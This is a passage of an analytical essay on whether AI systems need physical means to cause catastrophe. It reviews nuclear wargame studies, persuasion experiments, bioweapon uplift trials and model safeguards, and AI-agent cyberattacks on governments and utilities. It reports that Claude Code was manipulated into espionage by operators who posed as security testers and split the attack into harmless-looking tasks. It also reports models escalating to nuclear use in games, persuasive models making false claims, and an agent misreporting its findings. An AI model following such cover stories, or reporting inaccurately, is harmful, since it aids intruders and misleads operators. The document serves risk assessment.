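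GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used tactical nuclear weapons and lost every game to the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. A tester who had tried only the games without deadlines would have called it restrained. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's story.

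These results don't give the probability that a model would start a nuclear war. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The games had victory conditions, and the models played leaders with assigned temperaments, including one who was tolerant of risk. The prompts could also encourage attack. In one scenario, the aggressor read that "this opportunity may not come again". No humans played, so the tournament provides no evidence on whether people in the same roles would have done better. A model's choice also took effect at once in the game, whereas a real order passes through officers who can question it and who might die in the war that follows.

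In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found that models chose nuclear weapons much less often. They asked eight models from American and Chinese developers standalone multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the question framed the danger. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

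In the scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation the most often, in 58%.

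The gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since a model trying to beat an opponent may answer differently from one asked for advice. A model's answer to a single question is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a long crisis.

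Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models more likely to choose nuclear options. An officer who asks only once can't tell whether the model would answer differently the next time. Asking five times takes little effort, though, and if the answers disagreed, the officer would know not to rely on any of them.

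Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise addresses the risk of a model recommending a launch, but does much less about the risk of a model getting the facts wrong. A leader who would reject a chatbot's advice to attack might still act on a report about a ship's cargo without knowing where the report came from. Both studies tested what models recommend when someone else supplies the facts. In the ship case, the facts themselves were wrong, and neither study measures how often that happens or how often officers catch it.

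### Persuading the public

Most people who talk to chatbots have no authority over other people. To cause a disaster through them, a system would have to change many people's minds slightly or a few people's minds drastically.

Experiments have mostly studied small changes in opinion. Researchers ask people for their view on a political issue, have them talk to a model that argues for one side, and then measure how far their view has moved. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with many models and issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The conversations shifted opinions, and part of the shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again later. Training and instructing a model to be persuasive made more difference than using a bigger model or tailoring the argument to the individual. The most persuasive versions filled the conversation with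 factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong than in less persuasive versions.

On these results, a propagandist doesn't need the largest model and could adapt an open-weight one, which no company can switch off. But when a system persuades mainly by making a large number of claims, many of them false, journalists and opponents can check those claims. And if part of the effect fades, the propagandist has to keep contacting the same people, who can stop replying.

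Models now also seem to be better than skilled people at persuading others, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). But a relative advantage can sound alarming even when the absolute difference is small. If an expert changed three minds in a hundred and a model changed five, the model would be two-thirds more persuasive, but 95 people would still think what they thought before. The bigger difference is scale, because an expert can hold only one conversation at a time, while a company can run a million copies of a model.

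Small shifts in opinion can change the outcome when a decision is close. In an election with a million voters that one side would win by 505,000 to 495,000, the result flips if 5,001 people change sides. That could put a different person in charge of an army. But the new leader would still have to want a catastrophe, and rival campaigns would be using the same models to argue the other way. Someone who changes an answer in a survey also may not change their vote. Participants in these experiments have agreed to read the model's arguments, whereas most voters can easily ignore a political message.

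The experiments provide fairly good evidence against mass control of opinion, but almost none about the rare person whom a chatbot might talk into mass murder. An average over ordinary volunteers would not show an effect that appears in one person in a million, and no ethics board would let researchers look for it directly. Such a person would also need a means of killing on a large scale, which most people don't have.

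### Hired and deceived workers

A system that can pay people might not need to persuade them. The usual example is a 2023 test in which a worker solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4, but the test was staged, the model was an older one, and the work took a few seconds at a keyboard. Models have since become much better at long tasks, and in 2026 businesses have begun to advertise services that let an agent hire people for errands in the physical world.

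An advertisement for a service that lets AI agents hire people shows only that somebody is willing to sell it. To judge whether agents use it much, whether the workers turn up, and whether a system could run a project of many steps through strangers, we would need records of completed jobs, including who set the goal and who paid. If a human customer writes the instructions and the agent only books the courier, the agent adds little beyond convenience. The agent also needs an account and money, so somebody must have given it a payment card or it must have obtained funds another way. A hiring service can therefore act as a check by asking who is behind each job and refusing strange ones.

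People can be tricked into killing without any AI involvement. In February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and killed him. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show. The case supports the fear that a worker can carry out a terrible act without understanding it. But the plot killed one man, and its organisers needed trained agents, a chemical weapon they already had, and meetings in person to prepare the women.

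A crime can be split into innocent-looking tasks for people, just as Kapoor and Narayanan describe splitting one into innocent-looking requests to models. One worker might collect a parcel and another might rent a room, and neither would have reason to call the police. This works less well as the plan nears its goal, because some of the tasks in a mass killing are hard to disguise and need rare skills. Someone who can handle a dangerous pathogen safely will probably recognise it.

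### One reader or many

An AI system's plan is much more likely to succeed if it needs only one willing person, because a system with many users has many chances to find one. Defenders are more likely to stop a plan that needs a team, since any member can give it away.

If each recruit has an independent 5% chance of becoming suspicious and telling somebody who can stop the plan, the chance that nobody does is 36% with 20 recruits and about 0.6% with 100. But if splitting the work into harmless pieces cuts each recruit's chance of reporting to 0.1%, a plan with 100 recruits has about a 90% chance of staying secret. So the danger from hired workers depends mainly on how many steps of a catastrophe can pass for ordinary errands. Nobody has shown that enough of them can, and as far as public evidence goes, no AI system has managed even a small plot of this sort.

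Commanders who act on a model's output are more worrying, because a single order can move aircraft and armed crews, and the people who carry it out expect to act without knowing all the reasons. But a military also has reviewers, other sources of information and subordinates who can object, and in the ship case the review worked. Review protects least when time is short, which is also when an officer is most tempted to ask a model.

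The strong version of the access premise therefore fails for harm in general, because people act on a model's text using means that nobody gave the model. It is less clear whether the premise fails for catastrophe. The most plausible way for a reader to cause millions of deaths by mistake is to start a war by acting on a false report, and so far the public record contains one reported near-miss, which officials stopped before anyone boarded a ship. Checking and reporting protect much less against a reader who wants a catastrophe, since that person will check the model's answer only to make sure it works.

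## Knowledge passed to someone with a laboratory

A person who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon could ask a chatbot for help and do all the physical work themselves. People who reject the premise that AI must be given physical means to cause a catastrophe cite this route most often.

The route counts against the premise only if the model makes a difference. Researchers call that difference uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available resources. A trained microbiologist who would have built a weapon anyway and asks a model to tidy up some notes gets almost no uplift, and it would be odd to blame the model for the deaths. But if the attacker would have failed without the model, the model made the difference by supplying only text.

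Because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, they measure uplift with harmless stand-in tasks. Every stand-in leaves out part of the real task.

### Where text helps and where it runs out

Making and using such a weapon involves four broad stages.

| Stage | What text can offer | What text can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Summaries of published research, comparisons, schedules | Sound judgement about which ideas would work |
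| Obtaining materials | General advice on logistics | Money, and the consent of suppliers who check their customers |
| Laboratory work | Explanations of procedures, guesses about why an experiment failed | Practised hands, equipment and time |
| Release | General planning | Physical handling, and control over conditions on the day |

An attacker has to get through all four. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. A shortage of textbooks is unlikely to explain those failures. An expert adviser who could spot the cult's mistakes might have been more useful to it, and the worry about AI is that a model could now play that part. (An automated laboratory could also replace some of the handiwork, but somebody would have to connect the model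 to it.)

### Tests of laboratory troubleshooting

Experiments fail often, and experienced scientists are good at working out why. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to find out whether models can do the same. Virologists wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

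The scoring is strict. A question with four statements has 16 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 6% of the time, and with ten statements about 0.1% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, reports that 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. The leading model of 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

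Newer models have widened the gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in September 2026, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month.

These scores don't measure the ability to make a weapon. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Scores from different companies also may not be comparable, because Beam's developers used a set of 279 questions but left out the 172 that need images, while OpenAI used a set of 322. Models don't beat scientists at every task. When OpenAI asked Astra to find errors in well-known published procedures, it scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. A scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%, which was OpenAI's threshold for concern.

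A model's score measures the knowledge it contains, but a novice also has to get that knowledge out of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this on computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions, sometimes with several leading models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer coding problems, each with either the models or only the internet.

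On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts scored 32.5%, higher than the 25.3% scored by novices with models.

The study's headline figure is that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this is a ratio of odds. After statistical adjustment, accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large gain, though the results for the written questions are based on only ten people.

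In one long virology problem, the models didn't help. Novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding it was the main help a model could have given. The result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, at least for the virology test. The test's questions exclude openly hazardous material, so they differ from a request for help with a weapon, and a well-designed safeguard might reasonably let many of them through.

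### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence about practical work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

1. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience.
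2. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet without any AI.
3. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on five tasks. Together these resembled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in.
4. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it passed.

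The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so this measure showed no sign that the models helped.

However, there were only nine successes in all, so different outcomes for two or three people could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The work was harder for novices than almost anyone had predicted. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, while subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% and 27%.

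The group with models did better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step in 21 cases. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the results and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have lowered people's chances by about a quarter, more than doubled them, or had an effect anywhere in between.

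Over the eight weeks, participants who had models came to think the models were less useful, while participants without them grew more confident that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, turned off the models' safety filters, and let people do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It made other things harder, because participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help.

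### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

Novices may not know what to ask an AI model. An expert writing a test question uses precise technical language and includes the details that matter, but a beginner might type that the experiment "isn't working" and not notice that the answer is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that the best model scored by itself.

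Text is also a poor way to teach some skills. A video can show how to keep a sample clean or what healthy cells look like, which may explain why YouTube did so well. If the limits of text were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference.

There is evidence that the models were also at fault. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND. They reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for the task with the most computer work. In the original analysis, 56 people with models appeared to have made the right choices before they began the practical work, but only 12 (21%) succeeded. This made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

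But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice. (The 29 may also have been more careful people, in which case 41% is too optimistic for the rest.)

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift than the trial found, but a beginner could still ignore or misapply better advice, so measuring the uplift would require a new trial.

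### Why companies added safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its new model Claude Opus 4, including measures to stop it from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. The company had run uplift trials in which novices tried to plan a bioweapon using different resources, and biosecurity experts graded the results. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, novices with Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than those with Google search or earlier models.

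This evidence is weaker than the Active Site trial for judging whether a weapon would result. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants, and Hong and colleagues point out that most public studies involved written plans and information searches. A beginner can produce a much better plan and still be unable to carry it out.

Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the new protections. Its policy calls for them if a model reaches a certain level of danger, or if the company can't show that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

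OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected its coming models to reach the "High" level of biological risk in its safety policy and was increasing its testing. A model at this level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI still treats GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution, because the model passed the threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. The company says trials in real laboratories might eventually change this conclusion.

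Failing to rule out a risk is easily confused with showing that it exists. An airline that can't rule out a crack in a wing will ground the aircraft, which is sensible but doesn't show that the wing is cracked. When a model does badly on a test of basic virology, the result is reassuring because the model can't pass on knowledge it lacks. When later models do well, that reassurance disappears, but a good score doesn't prove that a novice could succeed. The safeguards of 2025 are therefore not evidence that Claude or ChatGPT could help a beginner kill thousands of people. The Active Site result doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary either, because the trial was too small to exclude a substantial effect.

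Precautions also hinder legitimate work, because misusing a virus and making a vaccine require some of the same knowledge. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, to stop turning away harmless ones. The company kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology.

### The models of late 2026

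Anthropic sorts the danger into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

Anthropic treats its strongest models as CB-1, though it says it is hard to be sure they qualify. It has judged each of them to be below CB-2, but wrote that this was "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5, from June 2026, than for earlier models. It also wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had good resources.

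In tests in September, biology experts who used a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards typically rated its help at 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist rated its help at zero. Nobody rated it equal to a world-leading expert.

The model also made mistakes that would matter more to a beginner. It presented guessed numbers as if they were established, got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and dismissed real obstacles until users challenged it. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. When scientifically trained staff tried to design a weapon with it, reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible. The company concludes that, with its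 safeguards in place, the risk of catastrophe is "low, but still not negligible".

The newest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the same model with strong biology safeguards, and that biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific projects. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so people can find a model indispensable for work that wouldn't succeed.

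Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new AI models in detail, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2. But he objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have put the model above that threshold, and he doubts that these methods would warn of a sudden improvement in advance. This criticism is fair, because the decision depends heavily on the judgement of a few experts.

A model reaches OpenAI's most serious level, "Critical", if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the work without a human. GPT-6 Astra fell below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests for this level. OpenAI warns that its tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities the tests missed.

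Some of the people AI developers worry about already have laboratories. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five such cases and points out that no law required Anthropic to act. Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, so these cases don't establish that anyone was building one. But they do show that studies of complete beginners leave out an important group. A trained scientist can recognise bad advice and carry out good advice, and may need help with only one unfamiliar part of a project.

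### Skill, supplies and public information

Many scientists are unconvinced that AI changes much. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few consider existing precautions sufficient. It also mentions a drug-discovery AI that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours when researchers ran it in reverse. A list of molecules only helps with planning, and somebody still has to make one and release it.

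The sceptics' main argument is that written instructions don't give people tacit knowledge, which is skill that they learn from practice and find hard to put into words. The Active Site trial supports this argument, since about 19 in 20 novices failed whether or not they had an AI model.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, 2026) replies that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days under supervision or weeks alone, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a full procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. The paper also points out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so many people already have the basic skills.

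More than half of the novices who worked without AI in the trial learned to grow cells, which experts had thought would be difficult, so Jia and colleagues are right that some skills come quickly. But very few people could combine several skills into a finished piece of work in eight weeks. The tacit-knowledge objection is therefore a strong answer to the fear that a chatbot could turn anyone with a grievance into a bioweapons maker within a month. It is much weaker for someone with a biology degree or a few years to practise. And models now outscore experts at the hardest skill on the list, working out why something failed, at least in written tests.

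Sceptics also argue that advice cannot replace restricted materials, and that a supplier who refuses an order stops even a clever attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that largely supports this for a lone attacker, whom governments may be able to block by cutting off information and materials. A state programme can mostly get both, so other countries have to deter it. Supplier checks also have gaps. Gounder criticises the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone get past such screening. In those tests, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten cases, and the company doubts that the grading reflects what would work in reality. Supplier checks are probably the best obstacle available, but only where suppliers carry them out.

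Noah Smith raises the remaining objection, that a model only repeats what a determined reader could have found with a search engine. The comparison group had internet access in both the Active Site trial and Zhang and colleagues' study, so the results measure what a model adds to a search engine. Models helped a great deal with answering difficult questions, but the trial could detect little benefit for finishing laboratory work. The information may well be public, but a beginner has to find it among thousands of papers and know which parts to believe. Smith's objection is strongest when the attacker already has the right paper, as in the one virology problem where models made no difference.

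### What a small uplift could mean

A simple calculation shows why researchers care about attackers who would almost certainly fail. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose the attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances at the four stages:

P = P(planning) × P(materials) × P(laboratory work) × P(release)

If the four probabilities are 50%, 1%, 2% and 10%, P is 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of successes among 1,000 people who try is 0.01. If a model raises the chance of getting through the laboratory work from 2% to 10%, P becomes 1 in 20,000 and the expected number of successes rises to 0.05. Each attacker is still 99.995% likely to fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1% to about 5%. If a success killed a million people, the model would have added 40,000 expected deaths.

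By the same formula, if stricter supply checks cut the chance of obtaining materials from 1% to 0.2%, the expected number of successes falls back to 0.01, even though the model is as helpful as before.

Nobody knows the inputs to this calculation. Intelligence agencies may have some idea how many people would try, but there is no reliable public figure, and a helpful model might encourage more people to start. The chance of success without AI is a guess, because there have been too few successful attacks to base an estimate on. A successful attack could kill anywhere from a handful of people to millions, or far more in RAND's scenario of several pathogens at once. The uplift is the only input anyone has measured in a laboratory, and Active Site's estimate of 1.4 is for a typical task with older models, not for a whole attack. The calculation must also include the share of dangerous requests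 that safeguards would stop, which will be lower for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

The calculation also depends on whom the model helps. Ten skilled teams, each with a 1% chance of success, would give 0.1 expected successes. If a model raised each team's chance to only 1.2%, it would add 0.02 expected successes, half as much as the fivefold improvement for a thousand beginners. Studies of novices can't detect this kind of improvement in skilled teams.

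Plausible changes to the inputs can change the result by a factor of a thousand. With ten beginners instead of a thousand, and an uplift of 1.4 instead of 5, the model adds about 0.00004 expected successes instead of 0.04. The strong version of the access premise requires that the model give no uplift, or too little ever to turn a failed attack into a successful one. The evidence can't rule that out for beginners, but it is harder to believe for trained scientists, who already have the laboratory and can tell when a model is wrong.

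## What a network connection can reach

An AI system with a command line and an internet connection can do physical harm without being given any equipment if it can reach actuators that are already on a network. An actuator is a device that turns a signal into a physical change, such as a motor, a valve or the switch that disconnects a power line. Releasing a pathogen requires making one first, but cutting off a city's water may not require making anything, because computers already run the pumps. Water companies, grid operators, hospitals and railways connected their actuators to networks long before language models became a concern.

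### From an office computer to a pump

Most intruders steal files and never move anything. To have a physical effect, an intruder usually has to get through several layers, which look roughly like this at a water company:

1. The office network carries email, bills and staff records. It exchanges data with the internet all day, so most intruders start here.
2. The industrial control system is the set of computers from which operators watch and run the plant. A careful company keeps it apart from the office network and lets very little traffic across.
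3. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small, rugged computer next to the machinery. It reads a sensor, such as the water level in a tank, and switches a pump on or off.
4. The pump moves the water.

Some safeguards don't depend on the network. High pressure pushes a relief valve open, whatever command the PLC has sent. An operator can run the pump by hand, and laboratory staff test the water. An attacker who controls the PLC still has to defeat these safeguards or do the damage before anyone notices.

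In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the office networks of three regional electricity companies before reaching the systems that controlled the grid. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. But the hackers had also wrecked some of the control equipment, so the companies had to run parts of the grid manually for months. A more automated grid, with fewer people who knew how to run it manually, might have taken longer to recover.

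Attackers can sometimes skip the office network, because some owners connect a PLC straight to the internet. The victim may also shut down the machinery even if the attackers never reach it. In May 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company shut down its pipeline for five days as a precaution.

An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from the internet and other outside networks, closes the most obvious route for an attack. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, still reached isolated computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on a USB stick, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. It is the best evidence that software can destroy machinery as well as switch it off. But its makers almost certainly had a government's resources and detailed knowledge of that plant.

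Attacks on safety equipment are more worrying than attacks on pumps. In 2017 a program called Triton interfered with the safety controllers at an industrial plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers registered a fault and shut the plant down, as designed. Cybersecurity Dive reports a newer case from Matthew Rogers, who leads work on industrial equipment at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). At one organisation, Iran-linked attackers planted PLC code that overrode the instructions for keeping the equipment within safe limits. Operators rarely examine a PLC that seems to be working, so code like this could remain there for years until an attacker wanted to use it.

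### What attackers with AI agents have reached

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an AI agent working inside other people's networks. In September 2025 the company discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

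People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting to exploit a flaw or using stolen passwords. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, getting in and looking around, while its operator spent two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, two and a half hours and six minutes, one person could in principle run about 25 such jobs at once.

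Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, all aimed at collecting information, and described no physical effects. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Such mistakes slow a spy down, but they could ruin a sabotage attempt if a wrong command set off an alarm. But the group seems to have passed its access on to other teams, and access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage.

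In July 2026 an operator used a group of AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the operator had built the system from two open-source projects and could run up to eight agents in parallel. The security company Dream found that the attack compromised 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records, according to *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026). Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack in August without publicly blaming a state.

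Accounts differ on how far the agents got into the energy sector. Lagonsin reports that they moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes them as scanning those organisations for weaknesses, a step that comes before breaking in. Even if they did get in, an energy company's office network is not its control system, and a nuclear safety agency regulates reactors but does not run them. The known losses are accounts and records, and there is no public sign that any plant or power line stopped working.

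Between December 2025 and February 2026, intruders also used commercial AI models to attack a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. The security company Dragos analysed 350 items from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had generated, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026). Although this count shows how much of the programming AI did, it doesn't measure how close the intruders came to controlling a pump.

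By the autumn such attacks were common enough for governments to issue general warnings. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about ready-made software that lets AI agents run hacking tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect.

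Some of these attacks caused downtime, and others gave attackers access they could use later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). Downtime goes a step beyond theft, but taking a website offline is still far from shutting down a physical pump.

The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI says that since at least October attackers have used AI agents against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It describes attacks that run from reconnaissance to data theft, but none in which the attackers operated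 machinery. The bureau named no victims and gave no number of incidents, and people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

An earlier FBI alert, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), warned that ARTEX, a free AI agent system built for security testing, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours, and the affected sectors included energy and healthcare. This is compatible with the NCSC's view that the weaknesses attackers exploit are old. AI agents have mainly changed who can exploit them and how many victims one person can attack in a day.

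### Attacks that changed something physical

The most visible attacks on machinery in 2026 seem to have needed little help from AI. That summer, hackers whom US states linked to Iran got into the water systems of dozens of small towns. Most of the towns had connected programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to the internet with default or weak passwords, according to the Chinese trade publication CBI News (2026). Axios reports in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that in some places the hackers affected the water pressure and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The attacks did not make the drinking water unsafe.

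Axios also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant around the same time. The plant shut down for four days, with no effect on the country's wider power supply.

According to CBI News, there was no evidence in mid-August that AI had been used in the water attacks. Soon afterwards, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that had played a key role in those attacks. The warning makes AI involvement more plausible, but it doesn't establish that the attackers in the towns used the script. They may have had no reason to use it, as Rogers said that none of the recent activity had exploited a catalogued software flaw in industrial equipment, because easier ways in were available.

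NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack on record, also came before today's AI agents. Russian military hackers released it in June 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread by itself to companies around the world, leaving their computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

The attacks that AI agents largely carried out and the attacks with known physical effects barely overlap:

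| Attack | Who did the hacking | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | People | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A self-spreading program written by people | More than $10 billion in losses, by a White House estimate |
| US water systems, 2026 | People, with AI use unproven | Pressure changes and precautionary boil-water notices |
| British power plant, 2026 | People, with AI use unproven | One plant shut for four days |
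| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Mostly an AI agent | Stolen information |
| Taiwanese government, 2026 | Mostly AI agents | Compromised accounts and stolen records |

Anyone who predicts an AI-run attack on a power grid is extrapolating from thefts of data. Those thefts don't show that agents are unable to cause physical effects, because the spies wanted information and had reason to avoid damaging anything.

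### How far these attacks are from a catastrophe

NotPetya cost ten times the lowest threshold, the $1 billion in California's SB 53, so a cyberattack can do damage on that scale without killing anyone. Some of that cost was lost business, though, which may not all count as property. The law also requires the AI to have acted without meaningful human oversight, and in the espionage campaign a person approved each major step. If AI agents caused losses like NotPetya's under that kind of supervision, a lawyer could argue that the law's definition didn't cover them.

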